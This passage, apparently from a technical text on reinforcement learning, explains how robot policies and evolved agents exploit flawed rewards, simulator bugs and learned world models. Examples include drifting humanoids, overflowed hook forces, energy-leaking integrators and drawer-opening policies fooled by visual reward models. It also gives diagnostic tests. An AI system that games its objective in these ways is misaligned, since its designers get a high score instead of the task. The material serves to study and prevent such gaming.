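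Bora worked alone and reports a single training lineage from one random seed, with no tests on a physical robot. The simulated motors had the simulator's limits, not those of the motors intended for the real robot. The measurements show that these failures can happen, but not how common they are. The mathematics behind the failures is easy to check and does not depend on the robot.

Walking robots often receive a speed command and earn a reward for matching it. When the command is zero and the robot drifts at speed $v$, a common tracking term is the bell-shaped curve

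$$r_{\text{track}} = \exp\left(-\frac{v^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width. It equals 1 when the robot stands still. With $\sigma = 0.5$ m/s, it is still worth 0.85 at a drift of 0.2 m/s, and the humanoid crept forward whenever the command was zero.

The curve is flat at the top. Near zero, the robot loses about $v^2/\sigma^2$ by drifting, so halving the drift divides the loss by four. Suppose that drifting also helps slightly in some other way, for example because stepping forward is easier than balancing on the spot, and that this benefit is about $bv$ for some positive $b$. Halving the drift only halves the benefit. The net gain is

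$$bv - \frac{v^2}{\sigma^2},$$

which is positive for every drift speed below $b\sigma^2$. However small $b$ is, some slow drift beats standing still, and the best drift speed is about $b\sigma^2/2$.

A narrower curve reduces the drift but can't remove it, and it gives a policy that starts far from the target almost no signal about which way to improve. At an error of 1 m/s, the tracking term is about 0.018 with $\sigma = 0.5$, but only about 0.0000001 with $\sigma = 0.25$.

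To repair the reward, Bora added a penalty proportional to the size of the drift, $-\lambda|v|$, known as an *L1 penalty*. A small drift now gains $bv$ and loses $\lambda v$, so if $\lambda$ is larger than $b$, every small drift lowers the total. The table shows the net effect of drifting, compared with standing still, for an invented benefit of $b = 0.4$ and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Drift (m/s) | Benefit | Tracking loss | Net without L1 cost | Net with L1 cost |
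|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.010 | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.039 | +0.001 | −0.049 |
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.148 | −0.068 | −0.168 |

Bora applied the L1 penalty only when the command was zero, since it would otherwise discourage walking. With a weight of 1.5, the measured drift was between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. The argument guarantees only that standing still earns more reward than slightly different behaviour, so moving fast could still earn more if its benefit is large. The designer also doesn't know $b$ beforehand and has to find a large enough $\lambda$ by trial and error.

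Flat terms are common. Popov and colleagues' distance rewards, $1-\tanh^2(wd)$ for a distance $d$, are also flat at $d=0$. This probably mattered less in their task, because the agent earned the much larger stacking reward once the brick was close enough to its target.

### A coordinate the reward omits

For rough terrain, Bora removed a penalty on twisting the waist. The penalty came from the settings for another robot, which, unlike this one, could turn at the hips. After the change, the waist was at its 45° limit at every time step.

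If no reward term includes a joint's angle $q$, the angle still affects the total reward indirectly, for example by shifting the robot's weight. Call this unintended effect $g(q)$. If $g$ rises steadily with $q$, even slightly, the best angle is the largest one available, so the search pushes the joint to its stop.

Detecting the twisted waist required looking at the joint angles, because the logged statistics did not show it. The twisted policy's average reward was 27.4, against 25.7 for the corrected one, and it fell in 2.8% of rollouts, against 5.3%. The rewards may not be comparable, since the correction changed the reward, but the difference in falls suggests that twisting the waist helped the robot stay up. An engineer might reasonably keep the twisted policy if only falls mattered, but would reject it if the robot had to face forwards or have room to turn its waist both ways.

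A quadratic penalty, $-\mu(q-q_0)^2$, pulls the joint back towards a chosen angle $q_0$. At the upper limit $q_{\max}$, the slope of the total is

$$g'(q_{\max}) - 2\mu\,(q_{\max}-q_0),$$

and if this is negative, the joint does better by moving away from the limit. With a steady slope $g'$, it settles at $q_0 + g'/(2\mu)$, which is slightly off the chosen angle because this penalty, too, is flat at its centre. Unlike a robot that should stand still, a waist can usually tolerate being a few degrees off.

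Bora's final version gave the policy a target angle for the waist and rewarded it for reaching that angle. The targets lay within 0.7 radians (40°) of straight ahead, and half were zero. The policy could then turn the waist on command and was rewarded for keeping it straight when the target was zero. In one replay, the target was 34° and the waist stayed between 28° and 36°. The tracking term was another bell-shaped curve, on which an error of 6° still scores about 0.76, so some error is unsurprising.

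Bora recommends giving every joint the policy controls a penalty or a target, along with a barrier that keeps it away from its limits. A designer can also impose such limits as constraints instead of penalties. To check for gaps, the designer can list the joints and cross off each one that appears in a reward term. Other physical quantities, such as contact forces and the body's heading, are worth listing too, because a search can push them to extremes just as easily.

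### A reference motion the robot cannot perform

Designers often specify a skill with a *reference motion*, a list of the joint angles the robot should have at each moment. The policy gets more reward the closer the robot's joints are to the reference, and a large penalty if the robot falls. Bora wrote such motions by hand to make the humanoid stand on one leg and lift the other. Every joint angle was within its limits, but the robot kept both feet on the ground.

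A robot standing still stays up only if its centre of mass is above the area its feet cover. In the lifted pose, the centre of mass was 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that matched the reference and held it would topple. The fall penalty ruled that out. The best remaining option was the motion whose joint angles were closest to the reference without making the robot fall. Matching joint angles doesn't require the foot to leave the ground, and a robot can match most of them with both feet down.

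Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting states and the exploration. Each improved the term it was aimed at, but none made the trained policy stand on one leg. Extra reward terms can change which of the possible motions scores as closest to the target, but they can't help if the target itself is impossible. When several changes each improve their own term without producing the target motion, it is worth checking whether that motion is possible.

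The repair was geometric. Tilting the supporting leg sideways at the hip, and tilting the ankle back by the same angle to keep the sole flat, moved the centre of mass by about 0.0095 metres per degree. Covering the whole distance would take

$$\frac{0.21}{0.0095} \approx 22^\circ.$$

Bora used 20°, which was within the joint's 27° limit and left the centre of mass 0.02 metres off. The next step was to play the repaired motion without a learned policy and watch the contacts. The foot stayed clear of the ground throughout.

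The skill was still hard to learn after the reference was repaired. A policy that had to discover the sideways tilt from the reward held the joint at 1° to 3° instead of the target 20°. Bora therefore sent the reference angles directly to the motors and let the policy add corrections. A policy that added no corrections would then perform the reference motion, so training only had to improve on it.

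The balance test suits slow motions such as this one. In walking and running, the centre of mass regularly passes outside the supporting foot and the next step restores balance, so a fast reference needs a test of the whole motion. Bora notes that references recorded from people are roughly feasible because a person has performed them, while hand-written ones may not be.

### Questions for each term

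The following questions apply to any reward written as a formula. A reward learned from images needs other tests because it has no separate terms to read.

- Can the robot earn this term, undo what it did, and earn it again?
- Exactly which point does the term measure, relative to what, and what is the easiest way to move either one?
- How much does the robot lose by missing the target slightly, and does any other term reward the miss?
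- Does the total reward fall at any stage of the intended motion?
- Which joints, forces and directions appear in no term, and would it matter if they went to their limits?
- Can this robot physically do what would earn the full reward?

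## Finding gaps in the simulator or learned model

A reward whose formula passes every check can still produce degenerate solutions, because most training takes place in a simulator and the reward measures only what happens there. When Sims evolved swimming creatures, he rewarded speed through the water, which was what he wanted, but some creatures gained speed from errors in his physics program.

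A physics engine, the program that computes the motion, advances the simulated world in short time steps. Engines differ in the details, but a typical step has four stages:

1. Add up the forces on each body, such as gravity, motor torques, friction and drag.
2. Integrate, which means using those forces to work out each body's velocity and position one time step later.
3. Detect collisions by checking which bodies now overlap.
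4. Compute contact forces that push overlapping bodies apart.

A real robot gets its energy from its motors, from losing height, or from something pushing it. A simulated robot can also get energy from a mistake at any of these stages.

### Forces with no source

Dharna and colleagues describe agents that Baker and co-workers trained to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine widely used in robotics research. The hiders locked the ramps in place so that the seekers could not use them to climb into the shelter. The seekers then brought a box to a locked ramp, jumped onto the box and rode it to the shelter. A person standing on a box can't move it this way without something outside to push against, but the simulation let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground.

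A miscalculated force can also hide damage. In 1997, Feldt evolved control software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. He expected the search to need many generations, but Lehman and colleagues report that it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

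The program stored the force on the hook in a number of limited size. A number too large for its storage can wrap round to zero. For example, an unsigned 16-bit whole number can go up to 65,535, and adding one more gives 0. The evolved controllers produced a force so large that the program sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, so the score was perfect. Feldt was right to reward low stress, but the simulator calculated it incorrectly.

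### Energy from the time step

Sims's swimmers exploited errors in the simulator's numerical integration. The simulator used Euler's method, which holds a body's velocity and the forces on it constant during each step. This worked well for typical motion, but errors accumulated when bodies moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts quickly and gained enough energy from the errors to travel at unrealistic speeds.

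A weight on a spring shows why fast motion matters. Let $x$ be its position, $v$ its velocity, $h$ the time step and $\omega$ its frequency in radians per second. Euler's method gives

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n.$$

The energy is proportional to $E = v^2 + \omega^2 x^2$. Substituting the new position and velocity gives

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\,E_n.$$

A frictionless spring should keep its energy, but this one gains some at every step. With a time step of one millisecond, a weight that oscillates once a second gains about 4% in a second. If it oscillates ten times a second, its energy grows about 51-fold in the same time. Drag takes some energy away from swimming creatures, but the effect still depends on the square of the frequency, so they gain far more from rapid twitching than from slow strokes.

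A small change to the method, called *semi-implicit* Euler, removes most of this growth. It updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to move the body. On the spring, the energy then fluctuates but does not keep growing, as long as $h\omega$ is below 2. Most of the simulated control tasks described in *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) use this method.

Even with better integration, they still worried about the time step. They note that simulated physics easily becomes unstable, mostly because of errors from dividing time into steps, and that smaller steps are more stable but need more computation. They add that learning agents are "better at discovering and exploiting instabilities", which seems to mean better than people. They credit Sims with the original observation that a search will find any bug that leaks energy, even a rounding error.

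### Contact forces that push too hard

Contact is harder to simulate than free motion because forces change abruptly when bodies touch. Many engines let bodies overlap slightly and push them apart with something like a damped spring. The force then depends on the depth of the overlap and how fast it is changing, as *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) explains.

If the time step is long, a falling body can sink deep into the ground before the engine detects the overlap. Suppose a 10-gram cell reaches the ground at 1 m/s, and the engine pushes it back with a force of 1,000 newtons per metre of overlap. In the table, the cell is just touching the ground at one check and overlaps it at the next. The example omits gravity and damping and uses semi-implicit Euler.

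| Time step | Overlap when detected | Speed after the bounce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 1 mm | 1.0 m/s |
| 5 ms | 5 mm | 1.5 m/s |
| 10 ms | 10 mm | 9.0 m/s |

With the 10 ms step, the 10 mm overlap produces a force of 10 newtons. The engine applies this force for the whole step, which changes the cell's velocity by 10 m/s, from 1 m/s downwards to 9 m/s upwards. With the 1 ms step, each push is much smaller, and nine of them send the cell back up at almost exactly its original speed. The velocity change from the first push grows with the square of the time step, because a longer step deepens the overlap and prolongs the force.

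Cheney and co-workers' soft robots exploited this kind of error. To save computation, their simulator set its time step automatically, using shorter steps for robots with more cells because it estimated they would be less stable. According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between checks, and the upward corrections made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across it. The researchers increased contact damping, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the simulator set the time step.

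Cheney's search was therefore adjusting the simulator's accuracy as well as the robot to improve the score. Any numerical setting that a candidate can change through its body, actions or position needs a fixed value or a limit that holds for every candidate.

Some contact exploits depend on a particular shape or angle. Sims's jumping creatures touched the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. The hiders in Baker's game pushed ramps into the corner of the play area at the right angle, which sent the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

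Subtler errors can also matter, because walking and grasping policies depend on how contacts slip. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* notes that MuJoCo's softened contacts can let objects glide at a distance from each other or slip as if through a thick fluid. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) found in *Contact Models in Robotics* that some common approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

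### When the model comes from data

Some searches use a learned model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next state from the current state and an action. Its predictions are most reliable in situations like the recorded ones, but a search may try actions that lead to very different situations.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained such a model in 2018 on a version of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs, and trained a controller entirely inside the model. As Dharna and colleagues recount, an early controller moved in a way that sometimes kept the monsters from firing for a whole rollout. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber thought such tricks were easier to find because the controller could also read the model's internal memory.

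The search favours these errors because it selects plans by their predicted value, which is their true value plus the model's error. Suppose many plans are equally good and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will look about 1.5 units better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2 units better.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect on published world models that predict features of camera images. Their main planner tried 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 with the smallest predicted distance from an image of the goal, and drew the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. It repeated this 30 times. In a task called Wall, which requires moving through a door between two rooms, they ran the current plan in a conventional simulator after every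 iteration.

Success rose to 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. A longer search is therefore not always harmful, but we can't tell from the predicted cost whether it is.

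Other scores computed from the model's predictions could not do this either. On Wall, the predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones about as well as a coin toss, partly because the model predicted a realistic ending for the failures too. Keeping the actions within the range of the training data reduced the loss on Wall from 52% to 37%, but made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. In that task, the failed plans mostly combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

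Tian and colleagues also trained a small network to infer actions from the predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This raised final success on Wall from 39% to 76%, even though the fault there came from the training data, in which some recorded positions did not match the images.

### How far ahead a wrong model can plan

On all 61 Wall problems where Tian and colleagues could compare a plan that worked with a later one that failed, the model gave the failing plan the lower cost. Such reversals are what *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls model exploitation. It uses *transition model* for the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under transition model $T$. For a given task and set of policies, two models $T$ and $T'$ are *exploitable* if the set contains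 policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

If $T$ is the real world and $T'$ the simulator, $\pi'$ scores higher than $\pi$ in the simulator, although $\pi$ is better in reality. The definition has the same form as that of hackable rewards, but here the reward stays fixed and the physics changes.

The theorem about value inversions therefore applies, so two models are exploitable on any policy set containing an open subset, unless the models are equivalent or one of them is trivial.

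For a finite set of policies, a safe alternative reward exists as long as the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line, but that condition doesn't guarantee a safe alternative transition model. A designer can use any numbers in a reward, but transition probabilities can't be negative and must add up to one. Changing them also affects which states a policy reaches later, so the policy's value doesn't change in proportion to the probabilities.

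The paper's counterexample has two states and two actions, and a policy starts in either state with equal probability. In each state one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing, and the rewarded action differs between the states. One policy always takes the rewarded action, a second takes the same action in both states and so earns the reward in only one, and a third never takes the rewarded action. The policies rank in that order, from best to worst, under any dynamics. Every pair of models is therefore equivalent, so no safe but different model exists.

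That example shows that the guarantee for rewards does not carry over, and the paper leaves open which conditions would replace it. The example doesn't show that finite sets are dangerous, because nothing can go wrong in it.

A more practical question is how large a reversal can be. Two models are *$\varepsilon$-exploitable* if they disagree about some pair of policies and each prefers its own favourite by more than $\varepsilon$, measured in total discounted reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper derives a planning length, the *safe horizon*, that rules such reversals out:

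$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}.$$

The model error $\delta$ is the largest difference between the two models' predictions after any single action:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\left|T(s'\mid s,a)-T'(s'\mid s,a)\right|.$$

Here $s$ is a state, $a$ an action and $s'$ a possible next state. If $\delta$ is 0.001, the two models' probabilities for any outcome of one step differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. The *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps whose rewards matter when the discount factor is $\gamma$. If it is at most $H$, no reversal can be larger than $\varepsilon$.

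With $\varepsilon = 1$, the reward for one perfect time step, the formula simplifies to

$$H(1,\delta) = 1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}.$$

An error of $\delta = 0.001$ gives a horizon of $H = 1 + 31.6 \approx 32.6$ steps, which corresponds to $\gamma \approx 0.969$. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, that is about two-thirds of a second. A horizon of 100 steps, about three times as long, requires $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ to be at least 99, so $\delta$ can be at most about 0.0001, a tenth of the earlier error.

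The proof starts from a known limit on how far the two models can disagree about the value of any one policy. With $h$ for the effective horizon, the limit is

$$B = h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

A reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ requires the disagreements about the two policies to add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Neither disagreement can exceed $B$, so no such reversal is possible when $B$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Setting $B=\varepsilon$ and solving for $h$ gives the formula.

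This is a worst case over all policies and states, including states that no sensible policy visits. Some pairs of models reach it, but most will have smaller reversals. The proof also covers only finitely many states and actions. In a simulator with continuous positions and no randomness, two models that place a foot a micrometre apart predict entirely different next states by this measure, so $\delta$ is 1 and $H(1,1)$ is 2 steps. For a robot, the formula is more useful for understanding how horizon and accuracy trade off than for choosing a number.

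A short horizon also doesn't protect against large errors. The planners Tian and colleagues tested looked only five predictions ahead, each covering five actions. Randomising the physics during training, or making a learned model pessimistic about unfamiliar states, can reduce the reward from an exploit, but neither identifies the fault.

### Testing a suspect simulator

The simplest test is to halve the time step while holding each action for the same simulated time, so that only the physics calculation changes. In the bouncing-cell example, going from 10 ms to 5 ms reduces the exit speed from 9 m/s to 1.5 m/s. A drop this sharp suggests a numerical exploit, though a legitimate but fragile gait may also fail after a small change. An unchanged score doesn't rule out a simulator fault, because a shorter step would not fix a force that acts without ground contact.

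An integrator that adjusts its own time step to meet a chosen accuracy can reduce the guesswork in setting the step by hand. *CENIC* (2025) presents one for simulating contact and notes that the right fixed step depends on object sizes, contact stiffness and control frequency, among other things. With fixed steps, objects in the paper's difficult scenes could rattle or pass through each other.

Tracking energy can show where an exploit gets its advantage. In each step, the robot's energy should not rise by more than the work done by its motors and any other outside forces. Some numerical drift is normal, so the allowed excess should be based on ordinary motion in the same simulator. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) measured the drift on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum whose energy should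 stay constant when no motor acts on it.

| Time step | Relative energy drift |
|---|---|
| 0.2 s (as supplied) | 0.00355 |
| 0.05 s | 0.00000419 |
| 0.01 s | 0.0000000152 |

At the supplied time step, the drift was large enough to hide a 30% error in the mass or length of a link. At a time step of 0.05 s, the energy check detected errors as small as 0.1%. The method does not cover walking robots with many contacts, where a sudden rise in energy that the motors could not have supplied is easier to recognise than slow drift.

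Checking contacts requires a record of penetration depth, which the engine may not supply. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) compared simulators and found that very few engines' own papers report it. The depth also depends on how stiff the user has made the contacts. A body at rest sinks by its load times the compliance (the overlap per unit of force), so figures from different set-ups aren't comparable. The 10-gram cell above would sink 0.1 mm at rest and about 3.2 mm during its bounce with the short step, so 10 mm in the same bounce would be a warning. The survey quotes an older comparison in which engines pushed past their stable time step "effectively simulate a different physics model which can no longer hold the object".

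Another test is to replay the recorded actions in a second engine. Even two correct simulators may soon give different results, because some motions amplify tiny rounding differences. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael replayed identical states and actions through 350 pairs of software releases. For a double pendulum balanced on a cart, the results from thirteen pairs ended far apart, although they had differed by at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step. The difference grew tenfold every 32 steps. They found no evidence that the physics had changed in any of the 350 pairs.

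Replaying a recorded trajectory in a second physics engine is most informative one step at a time. At each step, the second engine starts from the state recorded in the first and applies the recorded action, and the results are compared. If the engines disagree only when the robot gains its advantage, those moments are where to look for a bug. Running the policy itself in the second engine is also worthwhile, since it can correct small deviations that a fixed list of actions can't. The second engine should use a different contact method, or it may contain the same error.

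A short script can try extreme actions before any training. It can switch each motor between full forward and full reverse at every step, drop the robot from a height, press its parts together, and push objects into corners. Recorded forces should not fall to zero as the commands increase, and no speed should exceed what the motors could produce. A script that raised the drum pressure to its maximum and plotted the force on the hook might have revealed Feldt's overflow.

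A test script covers only the cases its writer thought of, so it is useful to test the simulator with a search as well. Tassa and colleagues ran several learning agents on every task and revised the designs until they were satisfied that the physics was stable and could not be exploited. An engineer can look for faults more directly by running a search that rewards any energy the motors can't account for. Feldt's experience led him to propose using evolution to find software bugs, and Lehman and colleagues credit that work with helping to start the field of search-based software engineering.

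## Testing a reward before training

A reward function can score any recorded or scripted motion, so before training begins, an engineer can measure how much reward an exploit would receive. The simplest tests need only a few scripted motions, and the most demanding need a few hundred rollouts of the starting policy.

### Scripted behaviours

Four short behaviours are enough for a first test: doing nothing, the suspected exploit, a clumsy but genuine attempt at the task, and a good performance. The engineer ranks them by judgement, then calculates the reward for each and compares the two rankings. Scripting motor commands is the safest way to produce the behaviours. Writing out the robot's positions by hand is quicker, but may produce a motion that the robot can't perform.

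The faulty brick-stacking reward from the Lego experiment shows why the test should include the clumsy attempt. The table assumes rewards of 0.125, 0.25 and 1 per time step for grasping, lifting and stacking, and an arm that acts 20 times a second for 7.5 seconds. The timings are invented.

| Behaviour | What happens | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The arm stays still | 0 |
| Clumsy attempt | Grasps at 2 s, lifts at 2.5 s, drops the brick at 3.5 s | 6.25 |
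| Exploit | Flips the brick at 1 s and leaves it | 32.5 |
| Good performance | Grasps at 2 s, lifts at 2.5 s, stacks at 4 s | 78.75 |

An arm that can't yet stack earns five times as much reward by flipping the brick as by lifting and dropping it, so early training would favour the flip. A test that compared the flip only with successful stacking would not reveal this problem. Measuring the height of the brick's centre instead would rank lifting and dropping above flipping.

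The scores have to cover whole rollouts that end under the same rules as in training. A survival bonus that looks harmless on a single step can add up over a rollout, as it did for the motionless humanoid.

### Sanity checks from research on driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to automated driving. It presents eight checks for reward functions, which also suit other tasks. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

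| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policies stay the same |
| Order of preference | The reward ranks two trips in the opposite order to people |
| Tolerance of risk | The reward accepts more crashes than people would |
| Loopholes | A bad behaviour earns more than the same trip with the fault edited out |
| Missing outcomes | Something that matters appears in no term |
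| Redundant outcomes | Two terms measure the same thing |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until one algorithm behaved well |
| Incomplete description | Nobody has written down the discount, time step or rules for ending a rollout |

To test how published rewards rank outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both scores, seven gave the crashing car a higher score.

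The other two might still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues worked out how often a car could crash before driving earned no more than staying parked. Let $G$ be the total reward of a trip and $p$ the chance that it succeeds. The two options tie when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

Suppose that staying parked earns 0, a successful 10 km trip earns 100, and a trip with a crash halfway earns −100. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of a successful trip is $p = 0.5$, or one successful trip for every crash. Since a crashed trip covers 5 km, driving earns more than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 15 km. To change that threshold to one crash every 500,000 km, the designer would have to score the crashed trip at about −5 million.

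Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17, by a rough estimate of those drivers' crash rate. One of the nine came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world safety standards.

A huge crash penalty may teach an untrained policy never to move, much as the humanoid learned to stand still. Knox and colleagues accept this, but they don't think the reward should understate the cost of a crash to prevent it. The designer can instead start from a more competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

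An engineer who suspects an exploit can use the loophole check. The engineer changes the suspicious rollout just enough to remove the fault, then scores both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. For the boat in the lagoon, the edited rollout would leave the lagoon and finish the course.

Thirteen of the 19 publications used shaping rewards, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the policy behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used for the tuning. They see no problem with revising a reward to make it a better measure of the outcome, and correcting a ranking that a scripted test has shown to be wrong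 does that.

### A visual reward that passed the usual checks

A *visual reward model* is a neural network that scores a rollout from camera images and a written instruction. It has no separate terms to inspect, so engineers tend to rely on checking whether it scores successes above failures and whether the success rate rises during training. Luo and colleagues found that a reward could pass both checks while the policy was learning to act on the wrong object.

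In the main task, a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it was already partly open. A *wrong-object failure* was a rollout in which the arm failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. Rollouts were classified using the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models did not receive.

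The arm used a *diffusion policy*, which starts each short sequence of actions as random noise and refines it in several steps. The first version, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it further by reinforcement learning. In some runs the reward was the success probability from Robometer, a visual reward model that takes eight frames of the rollout as input. In others it was the rating from a second model, RoboReward-8B. As a control, they trained on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

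| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three rows used the same starting policy, task and training method, so the difference comes from the reward. All five Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures, averaging 9.2 points more than the control (95% interval roughly 5 to 13).

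The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a Franka arm without further training, in 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% after the control training. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the control, but 120 trials per condition are too few to be sure of those gains.

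The first check passed because it averaged over two very different kinds of failure. Engineers often measure how well a model separates successes from failures by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer's AUROC was .850 against all failures, .914 against ordinary failures and only .539 against wrong-object failures. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong object, and the overall figure is the weighted average:

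$$\frac{72}{424}\times .539 + \frac{352}{424}\times .914 \approx .850.$$

Robometer's scores depended on whether a drawer was opening, but little on which one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", scores fell to almost zero. When the instruction named the upper drawer, rollouts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the upper one.

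The second check passed because the success rate rose. Ordinary failures, in which the arm achieved little, made up 68.7% of the starting policy's rollouts. Training turned some of these into successes and others into wrong-object failures, so the success rate alone would have shown steady progress.

### Which outcomes training makes more frequent

A simple model of training explains why both outcomes grew. Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy and $\pi(\tau)$ the probability that a new policy produces rollout $\tau$. Suppose that training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$:

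$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau) - \beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}.$$

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much the two policies differ. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty and increases the optimisation pressure.

Adding a little probability to rollout $\tau$ changes this total at the rate

$$r(\tau) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} - \beta.$$

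At the optimum, the rate must be the same for every rollout. Otherwise, moving probability from a rollout with a low rate to one with a high rate would increase the total. The logarithm must therefore equal $r(\tau)/\beta$ plus a constant, which gives

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

An *exponential tilt* multiplies each rollout's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

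Under weak optimisation $1/\beta$ is small, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. If an outcome starts with share $p_0$ and mean reward $\bar r_c$, and all rollouts together average $\bar r$, its new share is approximately

$$p_0\,\frac{1+\bar r_c/\beta}{1+\bar r/\beta} \approx p_0\left[1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}\right].$$

So an outcome becomes more frequent if its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if it scores lower than success. On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes .64 on average and wrong-object failures .61, while the mean over all rollouts was .32. Ordinary failures must therefore have averaged about .18.

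The table works out the tilt for $1/\beta = 2$, treating every rollout with the same outcome as if it earned the same reward.

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean reward | $e^{2r}$ | Share × $e^{2r}$ | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

At this strength, ordinary failures fall by 21 points, about as much as they did in the real training. Wrong-object failures rise by 9 points in the table, compared with a measured rise of 10.9 points.

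If each outcome had one fixed reward, stronger optimisation would eventually favour success, because its reward, .64, is the highest of the three. Wrong-object failures would peak at about 37% of rollouts and then decline. But real scores vary within each outcome, and under strong optimisation the highest individual scores matter most. In a smaller experiment, Luo and colleagues let the policy choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences and optimised that choice with Robometer. In one run, success fell from 12 to 4 rollouts out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54, a problem that tracking the success rate would have revealed.

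### The right comparison

The overall mean is the right comparison only if an exploit can replace any other rollout. In a second task, the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by position, regardless of colour. If training strengthened its preference for one position, it would stack the cube there more often and the other cube less often. A wrong-object stack would therefore mainly replace a correct stack.

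Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position. With a near-red decoy there and the target in the first position, wrong stacks scored .67 on average and correct ones .55. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would become more common, and their share of rollouts rose from 20% to 69%. With the two cubes swapped, wrong stacks scored .52 on average and correct ones .73. Luo and colleagues predicted no increase, and the share of wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

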